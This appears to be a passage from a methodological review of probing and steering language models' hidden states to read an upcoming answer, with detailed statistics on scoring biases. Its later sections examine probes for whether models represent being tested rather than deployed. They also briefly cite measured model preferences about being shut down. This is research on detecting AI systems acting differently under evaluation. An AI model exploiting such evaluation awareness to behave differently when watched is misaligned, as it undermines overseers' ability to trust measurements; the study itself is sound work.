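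Researchers could improve the design by measuring the lead from the first token at which a reader could work out the answer. In the parity task, that token is the last digit of the total. They could also replace "even" with "odd" in the fourth line of the model's response and recompute δ. If δ changes to match the edited word, the model is copying its answer from the text at that point.

### Reading the score from hidden states

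Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a regression that predicts δ from hidden states in one version works on another. They used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, on the hidden state at the latest token. They took this state from layer 21 of 36, but neighbouring layers worked about equally well. They kept all tokens from each response together in either the training set or the test set, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

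The numbers below are correlations between the predicted and the true δ on responses that the regression had not seen:

| Tested on | Trained on the same version | Trained on all three versions | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.444 |
| New answer words | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.728 |

The last column gives the results of a leave-one-condition-out test, in which the probe is trained on all conditions but one and tested on the one left out. This test excludes the comparison task, so the transfer results cover only three versions of a single task and don't show whether a readout works on a new kind of problem.

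Zhang and colleagues conclude that the versions share information about the upcoming answer but not the direction that encodes it, so a direction found in some versions is unreliable in the others.

This is well supported as practical advice but less certain as a claim about the model, because two different situations would produce the same table. Suppose a hidden state consists of only two numbers.

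In one situation, the direction actually moves. With the original wording, the first number equals the preference and the second is zero, and the new wording reverses these roles. A regression trained on the original wording learns the weights (1, 0), so its output doesn't depend on the preference under the new wording. A regression trained on both wordings learns (1, 1) and predicts the preference perfectly under each, even though the two wordings have no direction in common.

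In the other situation, a stable direction exists but the regression misses it. The first number equals the preference under both wordings. Under the original wording, the second number is a copy of the first. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it splits the weight between the two numbers and learns about (½, ½). Under the new wording, the second number is unrelated to the preference and adds noise. If it varies as much as the first number, the correlation between the regression's predictions and the preference drops to 0.71. A regression trained on both wordings learns to use only the first number and predicts the preference perfectly under either wording.

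More versions would help to distinguish these situations, because with three in total the regression had only two from which to learn what stays the same. If there is a stable direction that the regression missed, training on twenty wordings should teach it to ignore the accidental copies and do well on a twenty-first. It should still do poorly on the twenty-first if the direction moves with each wording.

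Results on other properties are mixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes that separate true statements from false ones. Adding an instruction to judge the statement changed the probe's direction a great deal, and for factual recall the directions with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular. But among prompts that all contained an instruction, the directions were closely aligned despite different wording, so rewording a prompt need not change the direction. The reworded prompt in the parity experiment also changed the labels and the last line, and any of these changes could have caused the drop to 0.44.

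A direction can also move without ruining the readout. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* showed this with probes for harmful requests. A researcher who wants to claim both that transfer failed and that the direction changed should therefore measure both.

The regression trained only on the original version also failed in different ways under the two shifts. Zhang and colleagues checked how often it correctly identified the favoured answer, counting only states where |δ| was at least 5. With the new answer words, it was right 82% of the time. An affine correction (a change of scale plus a constant) raised this to 94% but left the correlation at 0.74. For the reworded prompt, the same kind of correction raised the figure only from 72% to 78%. Many of the errors with the new answer words therefore came from a misplaced zero point, but most of those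 under the reworded prompt did not.

The errors in the version with new answer words can't all be attributed to those words, though, because the label before them also changed, from "Verdict" to "Decision". Two extra versions, one ending in "Verdict: affirmative" and the other in "Decision: yes", would separate the effects of the label and the answer words.

### What a better alignment could change

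Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the transfer by adjusting the hidden states so that their overall distributions in two versions matched more closely, in effect shifting and rescaling one set to fit the other. The correlations stayed weak and some became negative, so a difference in average and spread is not the whole problem. But this method does not use information about which state in one version corresponds to which state in the other, so it would not undo a rotation between the two sets.

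Stronger methods use matched pairs. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same items under two prompts and fitted maps from the hidden states under one prompt to those under the other. They began with a plain shift, then allowed rotation, stretching, a general affine map and finally a small neural network, testing each map on new items. The models included Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model in the parity experiment. The plain shift accounted for the largest share of the change. The affine map was the first to nearly recover how the items were arranged under the second prompt, and the neural network added little more. Many of these prompts changed the question, for example from the topic of a story to its emotion, which is a bigger change than rewording the same sum.

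The same approach could test the claim about moving directions. A researcher would take the same four numbers under both wordings, pair the hidden states at corresponding points in the template, and fit an affine map from the states under the new wording to those under the original. The old regression could then read the mapped states. If $w$ is its weight vector and the map sends a state $h$ to $Mh+b$, the prediction is, apart from the regression's own constant,

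$$w^{\top}(Mh+b)=(M^{\top}w)^{\top}h+w^{\top}b$$

This is an ordinary linear readout for the new wording, with the direction $M^{\top}w$. The within-version result of 0.95 already shows that some direction works for that wording. The experiment would test whether a map fitted without using δ produces such a direction. If the correlation rose from 0.44 to about 0.9, the direction would still differ between wordings, but in a predictable way, and the original readout would have failed to transfer because its direction had not been converted for the new wording.

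This can work even between different models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between the hidden states of three open-weight models on neutral text and used them to transfer probes from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. This result is encouraging, but the probes detected truthfulness and sentiment, so it doesn't show that a map would work for an answer that changes from token to token. Fitting a map also requires responses under the new wording, but a monitoring tool may have to work on prompts that nobody has seen before.

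### Preference and progress through the template

A simpler explanation for the high correlations within each version is that the regression might predict δ partly from the model's position in the template. As a response advances, δ tends to change in a regular way, and the hidden state contains information about that position.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to compress each hidden state into two sets of eight numbers, one trained to keep the information about δ and the other to keep the information about position. They then trained new probes to predict δ from each set. In the original version, the correlation was 0.94 for the δ set and 0.72 for the position set. It was 0.82 and 0.56 with the reworded prompt, and 0.79 and 0.62 with the new answer words. The position set was much better at predicting position. When the researchers shuffled the training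 labels, the separation disappeared.

Position alone cannot explain the readout of δ, because both sets would then have predicted δ equally well, and they did not. But the set meant for position still predicted δ with correlations well above 0.5, so the separation is far from complete. The training was also designed to produce this separation, so the result shows that a network can separate the two kinds of information but does not show that the model keeps them separate. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the original version alone, the separation was less reliable.

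A plot of δ against position supports the same conclusion more directly. It shows that δ varied substantially between responses at the same point in the template, which position cannot explain.

### Pushing on the preference

Steering is one way to test whether the model uses the information behind a readout. A researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs and observes what changes. In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues added the direction from a ridge regression at layer 24 to the hidden state of the latest token, then recomputed δ.

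The score moved very slightly in the intended direction. At the highest strength, the average shift was 0.115, and 68% of states moved the right way, compared with about half expected by chance. The average margin before the intervention was 2.58, so the average shift was only about 4% of the margin it had to overcome to change the favoured answer. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of states. In the small number of cases where the researchers let the model finish its response, no final answer changed.

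They also looked at individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. The output of some heads predicted δ with a correlation of up to 0.97. But in this experiment, the heads that predicted δ best did not influence it most. Intervening on them moved δ by 0.026, compared with 0.070 for randomly chosen heads.

It would be tempting to conclude that the preference is a by-product with no effect on the answer. The pilot cannot support that conclusion, partly because a regression direction may be a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions given by

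$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how the states vary within each class. The direction takes this variation into account when $\lambda$ is small, but is just the difference between the averages when $\lambda$ is very large. Sadeghi and Becker tested each direction at a strength chosen so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing was, and the general pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

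To see why, suppose the first number in a hidden state is the preference plus some noise, and the second number is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But a change in preference affects only the first number, while pushing along the probe's direction also lowers the second, so half of the push is unrelated to the preference. Ridge regression makes a similar adjustment for noise, so a weak effect along its direction is unsurprising. The parallel is not exact, because Sadeghi and Becker studied two-class concepts and limit their claim to directions of this form.

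Steering worked better in other experiments. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested it on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, including two of the Qwen models in which Zhang and colleagues replicated their lead. They averaged the states at the last token before the reasoning began, separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this direction at every generated token often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding random directions of the same length. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), steering also influenced whether Qwen3-4B called an external tool, a decision that a probe could predict with over 90% accuracy before the first reasoning token.

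These results do not necessarily contradict the pilot, because Cox and colleagues used a different kind of direction and pushed at every token, including those of the final answer. They acknowledge that they may partly have pushed the answer word itself. Steering had little success in the one reasoning model they tested. A better version of the parity test would push along the difference between averages at every token before the verdict line, and compare pushes before and after the commitment time. If early pushes changed the answer and late ones did not, the commitment time would mark a real change in the model's computation.

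## Changing the answer words

Of the three changes, only changing the answer words (a verbaliser shift) alters the definition of δ. In the parity experiment, the average lead hardly changed with the new words, although a regression trained on the other versions predicted δ less well. But Zhang and colleagues had asked the model to use the new words, so the prompt and the responses changed along with the score.

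To isolate the effect of the answer words, a researcher can keep the prompt and response fixed and score different words at the same points. The hidden states are then identical, so any difference in δ comes from the words. Rescoring takes little compute because it needs no new responses. However, if the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the model may give "affirmative" and "negative" such low probabilities that their ratio means little.

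### Prior preferences and synonyms

Language models tend to favour common words whatever the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally frequent categories. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and generally chose categories with common names more often (a correlation of 0.67).

With two answers, a preference of this kind adds roughly the same amount to every δ. If a model gives "yes" three times the probability of "no" before it has read the problem, each δ is too high by ln 3 = 1.10. Zhao and colleagues found that biases usually had this effect. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at a cut-off of 50%. Raising the cut-off to 68%, or from 0 to 0.75 in log-odds, gave 94% accuracy.

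Synonyms cause a different problem, because a model splits an answer's probability among the different ways of expressing it. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argues that the raw probability of a phrase is a poor score for this reason. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "correct" 0.20 and "no" 0.30. If a researcher scores only "yes" and "no", δ is −0.41 and favours no. If the researcher also counts "correct" as a yes, δ is 0.29 and favours yes.

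Zhang and colleagues add up the probabilities of each answer's verbalisers. This solves the problem only if the lists of verbalisers are complete, and lists of unequal length also create a bias. If the lists contain three forms of yes and one form of no, and all four have the same probability, δ is 1.10 only because the yes list is longer.

### Adding or averaging the tokens

The number of tokens in a word matters too, and its effect depends on how the researcher combines their probabilities. Suppose one answer word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and its rival has a single token with a probability of 0.5:

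| Rule | Two-token word | One-token word | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.80 | −0.69 | One-token word |
| Average per token | −0.40 | −0.69 | Two-token word |

The two-token word is less probable (0.45 against 0.50), but averaging over tokens raises its score because the second token is easy to predict after the first. If the second token were certain, averaging would take the square root of the word's probability, so a two-token word with a probability of 0.25 would tie with a one-token word at 0.5.

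Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found both effects when Llama 3.1 8B sorted texts by topic. With summed scores, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. With averaged scores, it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is nearly certain to follow "Business &".

Averaging causes more trouble when a researcher scores a complete final line and tracks δ through a response. The shared label "Verdict:" always cancels with sums, but with averages it cancels only if both lines have the same number of tokens. Suppose a two-token label precedes each of the two words above. If the label has a log-probability of −6, as it might in the middle of a calculation, the averages are −1.70 for the longer word and −2.23 for the shorter one, a gap of 0.53. At a label log-probability of −1, the gap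 is 0.11. The averaged score therefore changes as the model gets closer to writing "Verdict:", even if its preference between the answers stays the same.

Other length corrections can bias even a pair of one-token words. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes an option in the evaluation software lm-eval that divides each answer's log-probability by its length in bytes, which makes the result less dependent on the tokeniser. But "yes" has three bytes and "no" has two. If both words have a probability of 0.001, the division gives −2.30 for "yes" and −3.45 for "no", a false preference of 1.15 for "yes". At a probability of 0.5 each, the false preference shrinks to 0.12. For a two-answer score, it is safer to sum the log-probabilities without dividing by length, and to choose words with equal numbers of tokens.

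### Scoring a word alone or in its answer line

Zhang and colleagues usually computed a contextual score, which includes the answer line. For some of the states from their stricter replication, they also computed a bare score, which uses only the answer words. A bare score compares "yes" and "no" as the next words at a point where the model may be about to write a digit.

| Version | States | Correlation of the two scores | Same favoured answer |
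|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 | 0.998 | 100% |
| Reworded prompt | 250 | 0.994 | 88.8% |
| New answer words | 250 | 0.994 | 92.0% |
| Comparison task | 192 | 1.000 | 99.5% |

Every correlation is at least 0.994, but the two scores favoured different answers in 28 of the 250 states under the reworded prompt and in 20 with the new answer words.

A constant offset between two measurements of δ can change the favoured answer without lowering their correlation. Suppose the contextual δ is −1, 1 and 3 at three states, and the bare δ is 2 lower at each, so −3, −1 and 1. The correlation is exactly 1, because a constant difference doesn't affect it. But the sign of δ determines the favoured answer, which flips from yes to no at the middle state.

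Two scores can also favour the same answer in every state but correlate poorly. If one score is 5, 6 and 7 across three states and the other is 7, 5 and 6, both favour yes every time, but their correlation is −0.5. Researchers who compare two sets of answer words should therefore report both the correlation and the share of states with the same favoured answer.

Zhang and colleagues' figures do not show whether an offset caused the disagreements. An offset would change all the affected states in the same direction, for example from yes to no, while small random differences would change some in each direction. A correlation of 0.994 is consistent with such random differences, because it allows a scatter of about 11% of the overall spread in δ. If δ had a standard deviation of 10, the scatter would be about 1.1, enough to flip states whose δ is near zero.

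The two scores were also about equally accurate where they disagreed. Under the reworded prompt, the contextual score matched the model's eventual answer in 66.4% of the states and the bare score in 65.6%. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one score matches whenever they disagree, so these percentages imply that the contextual score matched in 15 of the 28 disputed states and the bare score in 13.

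Even a small offset can change the commitment time considerably. In the invented run used earlier to define commitment time, the lead was 3 tokens. If every value of δ in that run were 2 lower, the margin would not reach the threshold until token 8, and the lead would be 1 token.

### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple way to estimate the offset, which they called contextual calibration. (It is unrelated to the more common sense of calibration, matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.) They ran the same prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A" in place of the text to classify. An unbiased model should then find both answers equally likely, but with one sentiment prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They divided the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty input. With two answers, this amounts to a subtraction:

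$$\delta_{\text{cal}}(x)=\delta(x)-\delta(\text{N/A})$$

Here δ(N/A) is ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48. A review that the model rates 60% positive has a δ of 0.41, so its calibrated score is −0.07 and it now counts as negative.

The correction helped a lot when the bias was large. With eight examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter version fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy also depended on the choice of empty input. In a test with one example, it was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man."

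*Surface Form Competition* corrects for a word's prior probability in much the same way. Its baseline is the word's probability after a short neutral text, usually just the end of the prompt. For two answers, this again subtracts a constant from δ, so the two methods differ only in the text used to compute the constant.

Subtracting a constant can change which answer δ favours, but it cannot remove a bias that varies between problems or during a response.

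An input without content may also push the model towards one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence follows from a given text. When both the sentence and the text are replaced with "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment", probably because the two strings are the same. Subtracting that baseline introduces a new bias.

The parity task has no obvious empty input. Replacing the four numbers with "N/A" leaves nothing to add, and a baseline for the middle of a response would also need intermediate lines. A better baseline would be the average δ at the same point in the template over equal numbers of even and odd totals. If the model is about equally confident in both kinds of answer, its preferences for the two cancel and only the offset remains. At the first token, this average would also measure the suspected starting bias towards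 one word.

Calibration can go wrong when answers have several tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense applied the calibration of Zhao and colleagues to whole labels on eight classification datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight) fell from 54.2 to 15.4, because the method now favoured long labels. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for an empty input, which can be so small for a long label that dividing by it exaggerates small changes. Suppose the real text raises a short label's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and a long label's from one in a billion to one in ten million. The method chooses the long label because its probability rose a hundredfold and the short label's only threefold, although the model would almost never write the long label.

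The paper's own method averages the tokens before calibrating, and it raised the F1 score to 63.5. It did worse than raw probabilities on two datasets with only four and five simple labels, which could all appear in the prompt's examples. The parity task also has few answers, and its prompt states them, so calibration might not improve δ there.

### Option letters and answer text

In multiple-choice questions, a researcher can score either the letter of an option or its text. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared three formats. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the researcher scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the researcher scores their letters. A hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores their text.

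Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two scoring setups, and the second ranking largely reversed the first. Kendall's τ between the rankings was −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The reversal can't be attributed to the answer format alone, because the setups also differed in length correction, metric and the way they combined tasks. Across their wider tests, cloze scoring gave the more informative signal for models with two billion parameters, while scoring by answer letter became increasingly competitive for models with at least seven billion. One plausible reason is that letter scoring also requires the model to connect each letter to its option, which small models may do badly.

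Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for this connecting step in two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on four-option school science questions, using hidden states from the end of the option list and the few tokens before the answer letter. The first option is normally labelled A, so a probe that predicts the right option could be detecting either its position in the list or its letter. To separate the two, they shuffled the letters, kept the option texts in the same order, and tested the probes without retraining.

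At the end of the option list, the probes still identified the correct option's position but no longer its letter. Just before the answer, the reverse was true. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and later find its letter.

Their interventions complicate this account. They took the part of the hidden state that the probe reads and copied it into a run with a different correct answer. This strongly affected the output at the opening bracket just before the letter, but had almost no effect at the end of the option list, even though the probe can already read information about the answer there.

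They also trained a probe to judge each option separately, at the line break after it, and copied that reading between runs. Copying between options with the same letter restored 75% to 87% of the original letter's lost score in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen, but copying between options with the same text restored almost nothing. Some of the early signal therefore seems to depend on letters. The evidence covers one prompt template, and the models answered without written reasoning.

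A letter score can register a choice later than the model makes it. Between the option list and the answer, a model may already represent which option is right while its letter scores do not yet favor one. Methods that track only letter scores across layers, such as the one in *The Hard Decision Layer*, could therefore date a decision too late. A probe for the option's position would not have this delay, but it measures something different from the letter score.

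### Prompt sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Scoring only a fixed set of answer words can also make a model look more sensitive to its prompt than it is. If one prompt calls for "A" and another for "(1)", the model may give the correct answer both times but in a form that the researcher does not score.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with 12 prompt templates that varied the wording, the answer format (such as letters or numbers) and the way of asking for the answer. They scored multiple-choice questions in two ways. The first took the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. In the second, the model wrote an answer and another language model judged whether it matched the correct one. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across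 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test. On mathematics problems, a rule-based checker that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the automatic judge's, so a judge is not essential.

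Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their case is convincing for average accuracy on the easier tests, but their human check found more variation in individual answers. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 for only 52% of 50 questions. This variation matters for a readout of reasoning, which concerns individual questions, because average accuracy can stay the same while different questions go wrong.

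The effect of the scoring method also varies between models. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tried five ways of obtaining an answer from four older models on questions about irony, metaphor and similar uses of language. Scoring the option labels worked best for three of the models, but letting the model write its answer freely worked slightly better for the fourth.

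A judge can check δ at the end of a run. If the judged answers stay the same under a new prompt but δ just before the answer favors a different one, the scored words probably don't fit that prompt. A judge can't replace δ, because it needs a finished answer and δ is meant to be used before there is one.

### A procedure for testing answer words

A practical test starts with the original responses and rescores the same states with several sets of words. For a yes-or-no question, these should include:

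1. the exact words that the prompt requests, inside the exact answer line;
2. the same words without the line;
3. a longer list for each answer, with capitalised forms and synonyms;
4. another pair, such as "true" and "false", if the tokeniser splits both into the same number of tokens.

The researcher should fix these lists before seeing any results and give both answers the same number of forms. As before, no form should be the beginning of another.

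Equal lists don't guarantee equal prior preferences, so it is worth adding a version with swapped labels. One prompt asks for "A" if the total is even and "B" if it is odd, and a second prompt reverses the labels. In both cases, δ is the log-odds of A over B. If the model's preference for even is $s$ and its bias towards the letter A is $b$, then

$$\delta_1=s+b,\qquad \delta_2=-s+b,\qquad s=\frac{\delta_1-\delta_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}$$

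With $\delta_1=3$ and $\delta_2=-1$, the preference for even is 2 and the bias towards A is 1, provided that swapping the labels changes neither. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should insert the same intermediate lines into both responses and score both responses at the same points.

For each pair of word sets, researchers should report the correlation, the share of states with the same favoured answer, and the direction of the disagreements. They should also report the total probability of the scored words, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities is less reliable. Fitting a straight line to the two scores, $\delta_{\text{new}}=c+k\,\delta_{\text{old}}$, separates an offset $c$ from a change of scale $k$. Researchers should fit the line on some problems and test it on others, keeping all states from one problem in the same group. They should also repeat the comparison separately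 for early and late parts of the response.

| What the comparison shows | What it means |
|---|---|
| High correlation, $k$ near 1, and disagreements that disappear on new problems after subtracting $c$ | A mere offset |
| High correlation but $k$ far from 1 | A change of scale, so the threshold γ needs adjusting |
| An offset that changes during the response | A bias that depends on progress, so leads are not comparable |
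| Low correlation, or opposite answers with large margins on both scores, after these corrections | A different measured object |

Scores based on different answer words can measure different things without either being faulty. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a score based on letters and one based on answer text might disagree straight after the option list but agree just before the answer. A researcher who finds this pattern should report a separate commitment time for each score, because averaging the scores would hide the delay between when the model chooses an option and when it finds the option's letter.

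## Changing the prompt

In the parity experiment, a regression trained on the other versions transferred poorly to the one reworded prompt. One extra prompt can show that a readout depends on wording, but not how much readings usually vary between wordings or how many prompts a researcher would have to average over before the wording stopped mattering. Answering those questions requires testing many prompts on the same tasks.

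Noël's experiment examined a model's internal representation of being tested, not its reasoning. But researchers also build reasoning readouts with the same method, so those readouts could fail in the same way.

### Thirty-six wrappers around the same tasks

The method takes the usual difference between two average hidden states, one over prompts that announce an evaluation and one over prompts that resemble ordinary use, or deployment. The resulting direction then ranks new items, some from tests and some from real use. The reported score is the best separation at any layer $l$:

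$$\text{score}=\max_l\,|\mathrm{AUROC}_l-0.5|$$

A score of 0 means no separation at any layer, and 0.5 means perfect separation. Earlier studies treated this score as a property of the model and examined whether it grows with model size. But prompts can announce an evaluation in many ways, and the method doesn't specify one.

Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and combined them into all 36 possible pairs, called wrappers. The task texts inside the wrappers were byte-identical, so only the framing could cause a difference between two directions from the same model. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models under three wrappers that share one evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch the session live. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's parameter count.

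| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who used the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

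With only four models, a correlation can easily be large by chance. In the last row, for example, the three larger models score almost the same, so the negative correlation comes entirely from the smallest one. Noël therefore split the scoring items into random halves and fitted each wrapper's slope against model size separately on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples. A wrapper's slope is fairly repeatable for these four models, so the choice of items doesn't explain the disagreement between wrappers.

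Correlations also had both signs in two other model families, ranging from −0.62 to +1.00 for six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +1.00 for four sizes of OLMo-2. The share of wrappers giving each sign varied by model family. On OLMo-2, 83% gave a positive correlation, so a researcher using one random wrapper would get the minority result about one time in six.

The directions also vary. As the first section reported, the cosine between wrapper pairs is about 0.37. Adding items would not raise this cosine, because the direction from a single item already has a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from all the items. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part that all wrappers share, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing.

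However, a low cosine doesn't prove that two directions do different things. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors trained with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions, but each type shifted the model's output the intended way on average, and none was consistently best. With every type, 29% to 43% of the test samples still moved the wrong way, so a similar average effect is a weak form of agreement.

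### Dividing the variance between model and prompt

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests, gives a way to quantify the problem. It treats each score as a sum of effects. For model $m$, wrapper $w$ and item sample $i$,

$$X_{mwi}=\mu+a_m+b_w+c_i+(ab)_{mw}+(ac)_{mi}+(bc)_{wi}+e_{mwi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $e$ is the remainder, which includes the three-way interaction. The researcher wants to estimate $a_m$, which is how far the model differs from the others regardless of wrapper and items. The wrapper effect $b_w$ raises or lowers all models together, so it cannot change their order. The interaction $(ab)_{mw}$ can change the order because it is the part of a wrapper's effect that differs between models. In the table above, the 7B model ranks first with the agent framing and last with the API framing, which an effect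 common to all models could not produce.

Each effect has a variance. Averaging over $k$ wrappers and $n$ item samples shrinks the variances of the interactions but leaves the model's own variance $\sigma_m^2$ alone. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the averaged scores, leaving out effects common to all models, that comes from stable differences between models:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+V},\qquad V=\frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{kn}$$

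Here $V$ is the variance that averaging reduces in Noël's design.

A coefficient of 1 means that new wrappers and items would give the same ranking. Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.80. To report a model's level as well as its rank, they use a stricter coefficient, Φ, whose denominator also includes the effects common to all models. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines both coefficients for people rather than models, with models and prompt templates among the conditions to average over.

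Noël found that differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance. With the usual design of one wrapper and one item sample, $E\rho^2$ was 0.018 and Φ was 0.014.

The published coefficients are enough to recover the approximate size of each term. If the model variance is 1 unit, the wrapper interaction is about 46 units, the item interaction 3.4 and the remainder 5:

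| Design | Calculation | $E\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One wrapper, one item sample | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) | 0.018 |
| One wrapper, endless items | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
| Endless wrappers, four item samples | 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) | 0.541 |

An unlimited number of items would remove the 3.4 and the 5 but leave the 46. Adding wrappers helps much more because an unlimited number of them would remove the 46. The number of item samples in the last row, four, is inferred from the study's division of its items into four blocks and from the published figures, which agree with one another only if that number stays fixed. If that inference is right, the number of items would matter again once a study had enough wrappers, because only the item interaction keeps the coefficient at 0.541.

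A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion without estimating any variances. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Across the 36 wrappers, the rankings of the four models had a W of 0.066. In simulated studies of the same shape whose models truly differed, the median W was 0.74.

### How many prompts are enough

Noël recommends about nine wrappers for comparing models. Nine would be enough to reach a coefficient of 0.80 if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, with a spread of 0.102, but this assumption is optimistic. The measured spread is only 0.023 after averaging over wrappers. With that spread, nine wrappers would give a coefficient of only about 0.14, by the arithmetic above, and no number of wrappers would reach 0.80, because the coefficient for these models levels off at 0.541.

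When Noël treated the evaluation and deployment framings as separate sources of variation, the number of evaluation framings required rose to 56. On OLMo-2, whose models differ more, ten wrappers were enough without the optimistic assumption. Each estimate comes from only four models, so the evidence supports using several prompts much more strongly than it supports any particular number.

The coefficient also depends on which models a study compares. When Noël added a fourth family, the coefficient for comparing families with one wrapper rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. Every model in the new family had fewer than two billion parameters, so the family differed from the others in size as well as design. This larger difference made the families easier to rank without improving the measurement.

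Prompts can have a similar effect on measurements of what models write. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 88% depended on the prompt format. The coefficient for a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348 with five formats, and about 38 formats would be needed to reach 0.80. This was a short project by one researcher, and three of the models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis.

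### Unstated choices and a direction without meaning

A researcher who copies the published prompts exactly still has to make choices such as which layers to search for the best score, whether to skip tokens that contain only spaces, whether to shorten long prompts and how to encode line breaks. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other source. The coefficient was 0.526 for one fixed version and 0.041 when the result also had to hold across versions. Once during the project, changing only the line-break encoding reversed the sign of a main result. Publishing the code and the exact prompt files would remove most of this ambiguity.

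Zero is also the wrong baseline for the score. The absolute value counts separation of either sign, and the maximum picks the best of at least 24 layers, so even a meaningless direction scores above 0. The test items raise its score further, because the "testing" items are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests, and almost any direction picks up some of that difference in format. Random directions averaged an AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer.

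Noël built a better baseline from the materials of Manek's earlier study, which computed a direction by averaging the differences between paired prompts. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each difference before averaging, so the control direction uses the same prompts but carries no consistent information about evaluation. It reached 70% to 116% of the published score across four models and two prompt formats.

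One model beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations with one format, and two different models did with the other. These results show that most of each published score can be explained without assuming that the models have a sense of being tested, though they don't show that the models lack one.

### Whether the wrappers were too diverse

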